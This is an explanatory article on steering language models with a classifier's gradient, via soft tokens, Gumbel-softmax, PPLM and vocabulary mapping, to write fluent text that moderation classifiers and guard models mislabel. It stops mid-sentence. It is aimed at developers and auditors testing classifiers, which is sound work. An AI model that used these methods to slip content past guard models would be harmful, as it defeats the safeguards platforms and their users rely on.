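# Generating fluent adversarial inputs to test text moderation classifiers

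## Moderation classifiers, language models and adversarial inputs

A text moderation classifier is a model that labels text as allowed or as breaking a content rule. Newspapers and social networks run these classifiers on what people post. Companies that offer chatbots run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. A classifier used this way is called a guard model, and is often itself built on a language model. All these classifiers make mistakes, which their developers want to find before anyone else does. One way to find them is to have a language model write ordinary-sounding text and use a signal computed from the classifier to steer the writing towards passages the classifier mislabels.

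### From text to a decision

The classifier estimates the probability that a text breaks the rule, as a number between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and software blocks any text that scores above it or sends it to a human reviewer. For example, a discussion board for business news might have a single rule against posts about sport. The post "The club sold its stadium to a pension fund" might score 0.62, so the board would block it with a threshold of 0.5 but publish it with a threshold of 0.7.

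A false negative is a rule-breaking text that the system allows, and a false positive is a permitted text that it blocks. Suppose 100 of the board's 1,000 daily posts are about sport. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks 45 of the other 900, so its false-negative rate is 10% and its false-positive rate is 5%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 might cut the wrongful blocks to 9, or 1%, but the classifier would then catch perhaps only 70 of the sport posts.

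Most traffic is harmless, so operators tend to fix a low false-positive rate first and accept the resulting misses, which can be numerous. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) compared two kinds of open classifier at a false-positive rate of 1%. LeanGuard, a small model that outputs only a label, caught 44.8% of the harmful text. A guard model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict caught 10.1%, although the two designs do about equally well on the usual benchmark averages. The reasoning guard's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves few intermediate values for setting a strict threshold.

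Commercial services return similar output. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, a page of developer documentation, the company's classifier gives a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of thirteen categories. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and warns that upgrades to the underlying model may require developers to recalibrate. So a test covers the model and threshold in use on a given date. For example, a threshold of 0.4 would catch a text that scores 0.48, but a threshold of 0.5 would miss it.

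### Tokens, gradients and the probability of a sentence

Classifiers and language models both work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "bank" is usually a single token, while "refinancing" may split into two or three. Each token has an embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers learned in training. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. If embeddings had only two numbers, "match" might be at (0.9, 0.1), "game" at (0.8, 0.2) and "bond" at (0.1, 0.9).

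Since embeddings are just numbers, one can ask how the classifier's score would move if they shifted a little. The gradient is the answer: a list, for every number in every embedding, of how fast the score changes as that number grows. If the entry for the second number of "club" is −0.4, then raising that number by 0.05 lowers the score by about 0.02, from 0.62 to 0.60. For a small change δ to the embeddings x, the score p follows

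p(x + δ) ≈ p(x) + ∇p(x) · δ

where ∇p(x) is the gradient. One backward pass through the network yields all its entries at once, which is far cheaper than trying out replacement words one by one. The trouble is that a shifted embedding usually belongs to no word. There are plenty of points between "match" and "bond" and hardly any tokens, a gap that some methods bridge with soft tokens, weighted averages of token embeddings.

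A typical language model predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token that could follow the text so far. After "The central bank raised interest", for example, "rates" gets nearly all of the probability. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence. To generate text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it and repeats.

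Always picking the most likely token can lead to a poor sentence, and beam search guards against this by keeping several partial sentences at each step. Suppose the program keeps two, and the most likely first words are "The" (probability 0.5) and "A" (0.3). The most likely next word is "bank" in both cases, with probability 0.2 after "The" and 0.4 after "A", so "The bank" has a total probability of 0.10 and "A bank" has 0.12. A program that kept only "The" would have missed the more likely opening. Because beam search already ranks its candidates at every step, it is easy to add another criterion to the ranking, such as a classifier's score. Changing the choice of words to satisfy a second objective is called steering.

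Perplexity turns the same probabilities into a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ )

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as though the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If every token has a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100. Researchers use low perplexity as a rough stand-in for fluency, or how natural and grammatical a text reads. It is only rough because dull repetition has very low perplexity, and a striking sentence by a good writer can have high perplexity.

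### Encoders, guard models and probes

Most small classifiers in use in 2026 are encoders. An encoder processes the whole text in one pass, and every token can influence the representation of every other. A final layer then turns the result into a score. These models are fast and have roughly 100 million to 400 million parameters. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) compared encoders with Meta's Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard model, on the same machine. At one setting, the paper's 150-million-parameter encoder processed 245 conversations a second, while Llama Guard processed 1.3. The encoder also missed less of the harmful content, 42% compared with 66%, but this result is less reliable than the speeds because the test labels described the prompts while the classifiers judged the replies. The encoder did worst when an attacker had split a harmful request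 into innocent-looking parts over several turns. It received only the final exchange and missed about half of these cases.

Guard models built on language models work differently. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which the guard receives the conversation and predicts "safe" or "unsafe" as the next token, so its score is an ordinary next-token probability. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a family of these models from Alibaba's Qwen team, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and a third label, "controversial", for text whose safety depends on the policy. Another version applies a classifier at every token, so it can stop a reply partway through.

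Another variant takes the written policy as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that receive a policy along with the text and reason about whether the policy forbids the text. A conventional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples, so changing a rule means retraining. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the policy-reading models.

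The newest moderation classifiers are probes, which are very small classifiers that run on a chatbot's hidden states, the internal numbers its language model already computes as it writes. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) supplies probes for 29 open models and puts their overhead below 0.5%. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out that a probe works only with the model it was made for and cannot screen a message before that model has begun to process it.

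Operators also chain these designs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds, in which a probe that needs little compute classifies the clear cases and a second classifier handles texts that score between the thresholds. OpenAI likewise runs small classifiers before its slower reasoning model. A text that the first stage misclassifies by a wide enough margin never reaches the second, so a cascade can be weaker than its best classifier.

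Size is a poor guide to which classifier makes the fewest errors. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 open models on 79,331 texts. The models caught between 16% and 84% of the unsafe texts, and size did not correlate significantly with the share caught. A Qwen guard ranked first because its "controversial" label was counted as unsafe. Counting that label as safe lowers the share it catches from 84% to 47%, but raises the share of its flagged texts that are actually unsafe from about 69% to 89%.

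### What makes an input adversarial

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as samples altered to make a model predict what the attacker wants while staying similar to the original. For text, a definition that doesn't require an original is more useful. An adversarial input is a text that the classifier labels wrongly and that a competent reader would label without hesitation. For example, a plain match report is an adversarial input if the business board's classifier gives it 0.1. The same score for a post about a football club's bond issue doesn't show an error, because half the readers would call that post business. The definition covers mistakes in both directions, including harmless posts that the classifier blocks.

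Label preservation, the requirement that the true label stays what the tester intended, is easy to achieve with images. Pixel values are continuous, so a program can follow the gradient directly and change each pixel by less than the eye can notice, and a picture of a cat remains a picture of a cat. In text, even the smallest change is visible because it adds, deletes or swaps a character or a token, and the size of a change doesn't reliably indicate its effect on meaning. For a classifier that sorts headlines into good and bad news for shareholders, adding "not" to "The bank will cut its dividend" turns bad news into good. "The lender plans to pay investors less" shares almost no words with the original headline but deserves the same label. Limiting the number of changed words can therefore allow edits that change the label and exclude paraphrases that preserve it.

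One word can determine whether a request is dangerous, and some developers train their classifiers to account for this. The Qwen team generated pairs of requests that share a sentence pattern and differ only in that word, so that the model would not base its label on the surrounding wording. If a tester changes a word and the classifier's decision flips, the new decision may be correct because the request's meaning has changed.

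When a language model writes a text from scratch, the tester has no original to compare it with. The tester can ask for a post about sport, but someone still has to read the result and confirm that it is about sport.

Agreement on a text's "true label" can be hard to reach. *Undercurrent* (2026) counts a comment as toxic once its crowd score reaches 0.5, so the label of a comment near that score depends mostly on where the cutoff was set. Jeon and colleagues had seven automated judges label some 563,000 exchanges. The judges' agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Keeping only the rows on which they clearly agreed removed 45% of the data. Some "true" labels come from another classifier. About 85% of the texts that Harsh and colleagues used, including every safe one, were labelled using a score from Perspective API, a toxicity classifier.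 An apparent error on such a benchmark may be only a disagreement between two models. New text will soon be impossible to score the same way, because Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Three levels of access

How a tester can search for errors depends on their access to the classifier. With gradient access, which requires the model's weights, they can compute how the output changes with the internal inputs. With score access, they see only the output probabilities, and with label-only access, only the final decision. Security researchers more often speak of white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks, but they define these terms differently. NIST's black-box category includes attacks whose queries return labels or confidences, while *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and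 colleagues, 2024) counts access to probabilities as grey-box.

The developer of a classifier and anybody who downloads an open one, such as Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard or LeanGuard, have gradient access. A firm that uses a moderation service often has score access, as OpenAI's customers do. An ordinary user, who only sees a post disappear or a chatbot decline to answer, has label-only access at best, because a refusal could have come from the guard model or from the chatbot itself.

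An outside auditor has only the access the developer grants. Casper and colleagues found that, as of January 2024, the publicly known audits of leading AI systems had relied on querying the systems, along with limited documentation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least query access, since it yields evidence about the actual system, but warns that overly broad access could expose trade secrets or help attackers. Casper and colleagues argue for broader access and propose limiting the risk by letting auditors run any computation on the system, including computing gradients, without being able to copy the weights. This would be enough access for an auditor to steer a language model with a classifier's gradient.

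Testers get less information at each lower level of access. With scores alone, a tester can still try many variants and keep those whose score falls. With labels alone, the tester cannot tell whether a change helped until the decision flips. The tester can also attack an open classifier, called a surrogate, in the hope that the closed one makes the same mistakes. Gradients can be a problem even with full access. The reasoning guards that Na tested write about a hundred tokens before the verdict, and a gradient does not pass through the discrete choice of each token.

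### Why testers want fluent text

A program that follows only the gradient tends to produce strings of unrelated fragments. Such strings can fool a classifier, but the operator can block most of them with a perplexity cut-off, without changing the classifier. Some developers also train their classifiers on some kinds of garbled text. For example, the training data for the guard model in *AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, include typing errors, random character noise and digits in place of letters. Gibberish also tends not to meet the definition of an adversarial input, because no reader can give it a clear label.

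Errors on fluent text are more useful to a classifier's developers than errors on garbled text. If the business board's classifier misses readable posts about transfer fees and stadium loans, its developers learn that words about money keep it from detecting sport, and they can add those posts to the training data with the correct label. They would learn very little about the posts their users write from a string of fragments with the same low score. A filter for garbled text also does nothing against people who write fluently to evade moderation, though how many do so is an empirical question.

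## How a classifier's gradient steers a language model

Soft tokens let a classifier's gradient influence a language model's choice of words. A soft token is a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary that temporarily replaces the word at a given position. Its weights vary continuously, so the classifier's score has a gradient with respect to them. The program uses this gradient to adjust the weights, then replaces the mixture with a single word.

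### Soft tokens and the chain rule

Suppose a language model has written "The club postponed its next" and a program must choose the following word. Give each word j a weight πⱼ, where no weight is negative and all of them add up to 1. The soft token is then

e(π) = Σⱼ πⱼ e(j)

where e(j) is the embedding of word j. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, use this definition to attack classifiers, and *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same weighted sum to generate text. If one word has all the weight, the soft token equals that word's embedding, so ordinary text is a special case.

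Let s be the classifier's output for the soft token. Raising πⱼ slightly adds a little of e(j) to the mixture, so by the chain rule

∂s/∂πⱼ = ∇ₑs · e(j)

We call this slope cⱼ. One backward pass through the classifier gives ∇ₑs, and multiplying it by the table of embeddings gives a slope for every token in the vocabulary. The alternative is to run the classifier on every candidate token at every step, which *DIRECTOR* (2022) identifies as the weakness of FUDGE, an earlier steering method. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token post would take five million evaluations. However, the slopes are accurate only close to the current mixture, and most real tokens are far from it.

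The weights also have to remain positive and add up to 1 after each step. The usual solution is to adjust their logarithms, θⱼ = ln πⱼ, and rescale afterwards. In terms of these log-weights the gradient is

∂s/∂θⱼ = πⱼ (cⱼ − c̄)

where c̄ is the average slope, weighted by π. To lower the score, the program therefore takes weight from words with above-average slopes and gives it to words with below-average ones. The factor πⱼ means that a word with almost no weight hardly moves, however much it would help, so the result depends a good deal on the starting weights.

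### One step with three words

A simple example has a vocabulary of three words and a classifier for the business board that computes a "sport" logit, w · e, with w = (1, −1). The classifier converts this logit into a probability using p = 1/(1 + exp(−logit)), so logits of −2, 0 and 2 give probabilities of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88.

| Word | Embedding | "Sport" logit | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
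| match | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| market | (0, 2) | −2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| meeting | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With the starting weights, the soft token is (1.5, 0.5) and its logit is 1, which gives a "sport" probability of 0.73. Because the classifier is linear, each word's slope is its own logit, and the weighted average slope is 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1. The gradient on the log-weights is 0.6 × (2 − 1) = 0.6 for "match", 0.1 × (−2 − 1) = −0.3 for "market" and 0.3 × (0 − 1) = −0.3 for "meeting".

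A downhill step of size 2 subtracts 1.2 from the log-weight of "match" and adds 0.6 to those of "market" and "meeting". This multiplies the weight of "match" by 0.30 and the other two weights by 1.82. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.20 for "match", 0.20 for "market" and 0.60 for "meeting". The logit is then almost exactly 0, so the "sport" probability falls to 0.50. "Market" has a much lower logit than "meeting", but their log-weights increase by the same amount because "market" started with a third of the weight of "meeting".

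The new soft token is at (1.00, 1.00), the same point as the embedding of "meeting", even though that word has only 60% of the weight. The classifier therefore cannot distinguish the mixture from the word, but a program that drew a word from these weights would still pick "match" one time in five. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a mixture is unlikely to coincide exactly with a word, but its score may still be a poor guide to the score of any word in it.

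### Adding the language model's preferences

So far nothing keeps the sentence readable. Suppose the language model gives the three words probabilities of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40. A simple way to combine the two models is to score each word by

ln p(j) − λ · logit(j)

where p(j) is the language model's probability and λ sets the strength of the steering.

| λ | match | market | meeting | Chosen word |
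|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | −3.00 | −0.92 | match |
| 0.5 | −1.60 | −2.00 | −0.92 | meeting |
| 2 | −4.60 | 1.00 | −0.92 | market |

The program chooses "meeting" for any λ between about 0.16 and 1.04. Above that range it writes "The club postponed its next market", although the language model gave "market" a probability of only one in twenty. Raising λ never raises the classifier score, but it can make the text less likely.

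Bayes' rule gives a similar formula with no λ to set. As *DIRECTOR* explains, the probability of a word given a desired label is proportional to the language model's probability for the word times the classifier's probability for the label once the word is added. For the label "not sport", the three products are 0.55 × 0.12, 0.05 × 0.88 and 0.40 × 0.50. Rescaled to sum to 1, they give "match" 0.21, "market" 0.14 and "meeting" 0.65. "Market" does poorly because a probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how much the classifier can raise a word's chances. A logit has no such limit, so a large λ can outweigh any preference the language model has.

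None of this shows an error in the classifier. "The club postponed its next meeting" is not about sport, so the classifier is correct to give it a lower "sport" score, and the sentence is not an adversarial input. The formula rewards fluent text with a low score, and changing the subject is often the easiest way to produce it.

An adversarial input needs a word that keeps the post about sport and still scores low. Suppose the vocabulary also contained "fixture", with an embedding of (0.5, 1.5). Its logit would be −1 and its "sport" probability 0.27, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier would miss a post that a football fan would recognise as sport. The steering formula has no term that favours "fixture" over "meeting", so the tester has to supply that preference, for example by starting from an opening that can only continue as a match report.

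### Drawing words with Gumbel-softmax

A language model normally draws its next word at random, and this draw has no useful gradient because a tiny change in the weights nearly always leaves the word the same and occasionally replaces it with another. Two groups published the same solution in November 2016. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, gave it the name most people use, Gumbel-Softmax, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, worked out more of its properties.

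The method starts from an exact way to draw a word. For each word, take a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute the noise Gⱼ = −ln(−ln u), which follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. Add the noise to ln πⱼ and pick the word with the largest total. Over many draws, each word wins with a frequency of exactly πⱼ. All the randomness is now in the noise, which does not depend on the weights, and the only step without a gradient is picking the largest total. Gumbel-softmax replaces that step with a smooth version:

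yⱼ = exp((ln πⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((ln πₖ + Gₖ)/τ)

The result is a new set of weights y, from which the program builds a soft token as before. The temperature τ sets how strongly y concentrates on a single word. For example, if the starting weights are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and the noise is −0.3, 0.4 and 1.1, "meeting" has the largest total, so an ordinary draw would pick it. At a temperature of 0.1, the new weights are about (0.001, 0.000, 0.999), with nearly all the weight on "meeting". At a temperature of 1 they are (0.30, 0.10, 0.60), and at 10 they are (0.34, 0.30, 0.36), close to an even mixture of the three words.

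At low temperatures, the samples are close to real words, but the gradient varies greatly from one draw to the next. At high temperatures, the gradient is steadier, but the samples are mixtures of words that can't occur in real text. Jang and colleagues started with a high temperature and lowered it during training, while Maddison and colleagues kept theirs fixed and did not find that lowering it mattered.

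The straight-through variant passes a real word to the next network and uses the smooth version only for the backward pass. The classifier then always scores actual text, but the gradient comes from a slightly different calculation. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same temperature trade-off for this variant, in which a smaller temperature gives low bias but high variance. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, the plain version did better than the straight-through one in all four comparisons, but these used small models of handwritten digits, so the results may not carry over to text.

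An older technique, the score-function estimator (also called REINFORCE), needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradient, so it can be used to test classifiers that expose only scores. It samples words and raises the probability of those that score well. Its estimates are correct on average but very noisy. When Maddison and colleagues compared their method with refined versions of this estimator on image models, neither performed better in every case.

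Guo and colleagues apply Gumbel-softmax at every position of a sentence at once.

### The rounding problem

Eventually the program has to replace the mixture with a word, and a low score for the mixture doesn't guarantee a low score for any of the words in it. In the simplest case, there are two words, at +1 and −1 on a line, and the classifier's logit at position x is x². Either word alone gives a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.73. An equal mixture is at 0, where the logit is 0 and the probability is 0.50. Gradient descent moves toward this midpoint because the score is lowest there, but no word is there, so rounding to either word brings the probability back to 0.73.

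The three-word classifier was linear, so the logit of a mixture was the average of the words' logits, and at least one word had to score as low as the mixture. Neural networks are not linear, so a mixture can score lower than every word in it. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) also points out that a language model gives no probability to points that correspond to no text.

Maddison and colleagues call the loss from rounding an "integrality gap". If the temperature is too high, the network can learn to pass information through precise in-between values, which rounding then destroys. They prove that with n options, a temperature no higher than 1/(n − 1) keeps the samples from concentrating around any point in the interior. For three words the limit is 0.5. For a vocabulary of 50,000 it is about 0.00002, where the gradient would be too erratic to use. They call the limit conservative and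 leave the best temperature to be found by experiment. Lowering the temperature also doesn't change how the classifier responds to inputs that fall between words, so the only sure check is to round first and then score the finished text.

A large network may also process a mixture in an unexpected way. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave language models soft tokens instead of words while the models worked through mathematics problems. Over nearly a million steps, one model's next-word predictions were almost the same as if it had received only the word with the highest weight. When the researchers set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, traces of both words appeared in the first two or three layers, but after that the word with the higher weight dominated.

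If guard models built on language models behave this way, a mixture's score mostly reflects the word with the most weight. Rounding would then do less damage, but the gradient would be a poor guide to the other candidates. This may not hold for small encoders, which Wu and colleagues did not test.

The risk grows when a program feeds soft tokens back into the language model to generate further text. Wu and colleagues argue that a weighted average stays within the region spanned by real embeddings, which should limit the harm. But *CoTS* (2026) warns that repeated soft tokens can make a frozen model's output unstable or repetitive. To counter this, it blends each soft token with the embedding of a word the model has sampled.

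### Plug and Play Language Models

The best-known system that uses a classifier's gradient inside a language model is PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models*. They designed it to control the topic or tone of text generated by GPT-2 (345 million parameters) without retraining the model. Their classifier averaged GPT-2's hidden states over the text so far and passed the result through a single layer, with roughly a thousand parameters for each attribute. For topics, they used a simpler method, which was to push up the total probability of a list of keywords.

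PPLM steers GPT-2 by changing the activations the model stores for earlier text, without changing its weights. As a transformer processes a passage, each layer stores two vectors per token, called a key and a value. Earlier text affects later predictions only through these vectors. PPLM performs the following steps for each new token.

1. GPT-2 computes its usual probabilities for the next token.
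2. The system builds a soft token from those probabilities and runs it through GPT-2, which gives an estimate of the hidden state that would come next. The classifier scores the result.
3. A backward pass computes how the classifier's score depends on the stored keys and values, and the system shifts them a little in the desired direction.
4. After three to ten such shifts, GPT-2 computes a new set of probabilities from the altered activations.
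5. The system blends these with the original probabilities and draws a token.

The shift in step 3 follows the rule

ΔH ← ΔH + α · ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

where H stands for the stored activations, ΔH for the accumulated change, a for the desired attribute and α for the step size. Dividing by the length of the gradient, raised to a power γ, keeps the steps from varying too much in size. In step 2 the researchers considered Gumbel-softmax but rejected it because it would slow convergence. They used the plain probabilities as weights, accepting a biased estimate. The procedure looks only one token ahead, so it can't plan for a word that would pay off later in the sentence.

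#### How PPLM protects fluency

Dathathri and colleagues found that using the attribute gradient alone soon leads to unrealistic text that satisfies the classifier. They compared this text to the images that researchers had made to fool image classifiers. They added two safeguards that both use the unmodified GPT-2 as a reference.

During the shifts, PPLM penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For altered probabilities p̃ and original probabilities p, the divergence is Σ p̃ ln(p̃/p), which is 0 when the two are identical. If steering changed the three words' probabilities from (0.55, 0.05, 0.40) to (0.20, 0.20, 0.60), the divergence would be 0.32. PPLM multiplies the divergence by a small constant, usually 0.01, and includes it in the gradient.

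The other safeguard is the blend in step 5, which is a geometric mean:

p_final ∝ p̃^g · p^(1−g)

The researchers set g between 0.8 and 0.95. With g at 0.9, the three altered probabilities become about (0.23, 0.18, 0.59), so the blend undoes only a little of the steering. It has a larger effect on tokens that were very unlikely before steering. If steering raised a token from one in a million to 0.2, the blend would cut it to about 0.06 before rescaling. That is still an enormous increase, so at these settings the blend makes bizarre words less frequent but doesn't exclude them. PPLM also samples only from the ten most likely tokens at each step.

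The safeguards were not always enough. In one test, the researchers raised the step size for the topic "science" from 0.0001 to 0.1. The text became steadily more scientific up to 0.04, but at 0.05 it just repeated the word "experiment". Stopping the shifts after the first 20 tokens prevented much of this repetition.

In the sentiment experiment, gradient steering lowered annotators' fluency rating of GPT-2's output from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. Perplexity, measured with a separate language model, barely changed (42.1 before and 41.8 after), so a tester who relied on it alone would have missed the drop in fluency. In the topic experiment, the fluency rating fell less, from 3.60 to 3.39.

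Part of the remaining fluency may come from the language model itself. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that a model's layers tend to pull disturbed activations back toward regions that produce coherent text. The paper maps these regions and finds that steering moves activations from one to another. This would explain why moderate shifts leave the grammar intact, although the paper did not examine PPLM.

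#### What the gradient added

PPLM can also use its classifier without a gradient, by generating several passages and keeping the one that scores best. Dathathri and colleagues tested this separately with ten passages at a time, and human annotators judged whether the chosen passage had the intended topic or sentiment.

| Method | On topic | Intended sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 11.1% | 19.3% |
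| Ranking only | 15.8% | 41.5% |
| Gradient only | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Gradient and ranking | 51.7% | 73.7% |

For topics, the gradient produced nearly all of the steering effect. For sentiment, ranking samples worked about as well as using the gradient alone, and ranking did not reduce fluency. The researchers' explanation is that GPT-2 often writes a negative sentence by chance, so a handful of samples usually contains one, while a passage on a given topic is rarer. The same reasoning should apply to moderation classifiers. If a classifier makes many errors on ordinary text, a tester who can see its scores can find them by sampling, and gradients become worth using when errors are rare.

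Ranking passages by score can select repetitive ones, so the system also measured how many distinct words and short phrases each passage contained and discarded those below a cut-off.

#### Detoxification

In the application closest to moderation, the researchers tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. They trained a single-layer classifier on public comments labelled for toxicity and used it to steer GPT-2 away from high toxicity scores. Four volunteers then labelled 50 unsteered and 50 steered passages for each prompt as toxic or not.

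Ten of the prompts were trigger strings, nonsensical sequences that another team's program had optimised to provoke toxic text. Steering cut the number of toxic passages from 318 to 23 out of 500 (63.6% to 4.6%), with a drop for every trigger. The effect was much weaker for the three natural prompts, each the name of a group of people. Toxic passages fell from 5 to 3 out of 50 for one prompt and from 6 to 2 for another, but rose from 4 to 5 for the third. None of these changes was statistically significant (p = 0.23, 0.07 and 0.36). The results support the paper's claim that the method works well on trigger strings, but not its claim that it works well on natural prompts. Because so few passages were toxic before steering, a test with 50 samples per prompt could have detected only a very large effect.

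The success with the triggers shows a problem with using steering to find adversarial inputs. Volunteers who had not seen the classifier's scores agreed that the steered text was less toxic. Steering had changed the text's subject or wording, just as "meeting" replaced "match". This is useful to a developer cleaning up a chatbot, but a tester needs text that is still toxic and that the classifier scores low. Any such cases would be among the 23 passages that people still called toxic. Other researchers have since modified PPLM to write training data for classifiers, where a change in the true label is directly harmful because it puts wrong labels into the data.

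#### A modern relative

Researchers still steer models with the gradients of small classifiers on hidden activations. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with two hidden layers to recognise several tones and debating styles at once, and used its gradient to shift the activations of models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Their method, K-Steering, uses a binary search to find the largest shift at which another language model still rates the output as coherent. It has no penalty like PPLM's. They also found that several large steps in a row degraded the text, while a larger number of small steps improved the steering.

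A second classifier, trained on separate data, checked the results by measuring tone from the model's final layer. A language model also read the text from 15 comparisons with an older steering method, chosen because this classifier measured the largest differences in them, and agreed with the classifier in 10. So a classifier on hidden activations can register a change that a reader of the text does not find.

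### Classifiers with their own tokenizer

PPLM's classifier was made for GPT-2 and took GPT-2's hidden states as its input. A moderation classifier is a separate network that takes text as input and has its own tokenizer and embeddings. To steer a language model with it, a program has to carry the gradient from the classifier's embeddings back to the language model's token weights. The formula for the soft token multiplies each weight πⱼ, which refers to a token in the language model's vocabulary, by the classifier's embedding e(j) for the same token, so that term is undefined if the classifier has no token j.

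If the language model has a single token for "refinancing" but the classifier splits the word into "refin" and "ancing", the classifier needs two vectors for that word instead of one, and every later token shifts by one position. A mixture of "refinancing" and "loan" would then have to be both two tokens and one token long. Even when both vocabularies contain a word, it may be entry 812 in one and 20,467 in the other, and the two models' embeddings may differ in length.

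*Plug and Play with Prompts* (2024) steers a generator with a trained prompt and requires the generator and the classifier to have the same vocabulary. Researchers have found several ways to use a classifier with a different vocabulary.

One option is to rebuild the classifier with the language model's embedding table. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022) does this, then fine-tunes the classifier on labelled data. The resulting sentiment classifier was about 92% accurate on one standard test set and 98% on another, so the change seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. But a tester who rebuilds a moderation classifier this way ends up with a surrogate whose errors may differ from the original's, even though the tester has the original's weights.

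Another option is to train a new language model with the classifier's tokenizer. Guo and colleagues did this to attack classifiers based on BERT, a widely used encoder, and used the new model to supply the fluency term. This leaves the classifier unchanged, but the tester must use a model they have the resources to train instead of the best one available. For classifiers based on GPT-2, Guo and colleagues could use GPT-2 itself. The same approach works for many guard models, because a guard fine-tuned from an open language model normally keeps that model's tokenizer, so the original model can generate the text.

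A third approach translates between the vocabularies. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, call the assumption of a shared vocabulary "very restrictive" and replace it with a large matrix M. Each row stands for one of the generator's tokens and lists the matching tokens of the classifier. The classifier's input is then

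W = P · M · E

where P holds the generator's word weights at each position and E is the classifier's embedding table. Tokens that exist in both vocabularies map one to one. For the rest, Roth and colleagues run the classifier's tokenizer on the token and give its pieces equal weights. "Refinancing" would become half "refin" and half "ancing", averaged into a single vector. The gradient can flow through this, but the classifier never receives such a vector when it processes real text, where the pieces arrive one after the other. The mapping adds an approximation on top of the soft token's own.

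Some mismatches remain even with a shared tokenizer, because a program that chooses tokens one at a time can produce a sequence the tokenizer would never create. In an example from Guo and colleagues, "jui" followed by "cy" forms "juicy", which the tokenizer splits into "juic" and "y". They found such differences in about 2% of tokens. As with rounding, the remedy is to convert the finished output to plain text, run it through the classifier from the beginning, and count only the errors that remain.

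The program can also avoid the vocabulary problem by writing out each candidate continuation as a string and letting the classifier tokenize and score it as usual. This method doesn't need the classifier's weights, shared embeddings or soft tokens. But it gives no gradients for the rest of the vocabulary, so to limit computation the program can score only the few continuations to which the language model assigns high probability.

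## Optimising a whole sentence: energy functions and what they guarantee

A program that guides generation one word at a time has to choose each word before the rest of the sentence exists. The classifier's score for an unfinished sentence may differ a lot from its score for the finished text, and the program can't revise an early word that turns out badly. Energy-based methods instead start with a complete draft and adjust all its words together.

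### The cost of choosing words in order

Suppose a program is writing a match report for the business board and needs a low "sport" score. It has written "Their", and the language model gives "side" and "keeper" equal probability as the next word. The classifier scores "Their side" at 0.3 and "Their keeper" at 0.6, so a program that chooses one word at a time picks "side". However, 90% of the continuations of "Their side" mention a league or a scoreline and score 0.8, while the rest score 0.2, for an average of 0.74. Half of the continuations of "Their keeper" are about the player's contract and score 0.1, and the other half score 0.7, for an average of 0.40. "Keeper" is therefore the better choice, even though it scores worse than "side" when the sentence is unfinished.

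Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, give the exact rule for looking ahead:

p(word | label) ∝ p(word) · (average of φ over all completions)

where φ is the classifier's probability that a complete text has the desired label, and the average weights each completion by its probability under the language model. For the label "not sport", the averages are 0.26 after "side" and 0.60 after "keeper", so the program should pick "keeper" 70% of the time. Using the scores of the unfinished sentences, it would pick "keeper" only 36% of the time.

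Computing the exact average is infeasible. With 20 tokens still to write and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ completions, and there is no known way to score a shared opening once and reuse the result. FUDGE avoids this by training a classifier on unfinished texts, but a tester who did the same would be searching for the new classifier's errors instead of those of the classifier being tested.

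Ahmed and colleagues' own method, SConE, keeps the original classifier. For each likely next word, a small auxiliary language model writes one sample completion, s. SConE then works out which other words could plausibly stand at each position of s and averages their embeddings, which amounts to a soft token at every position. It estimates the average score as

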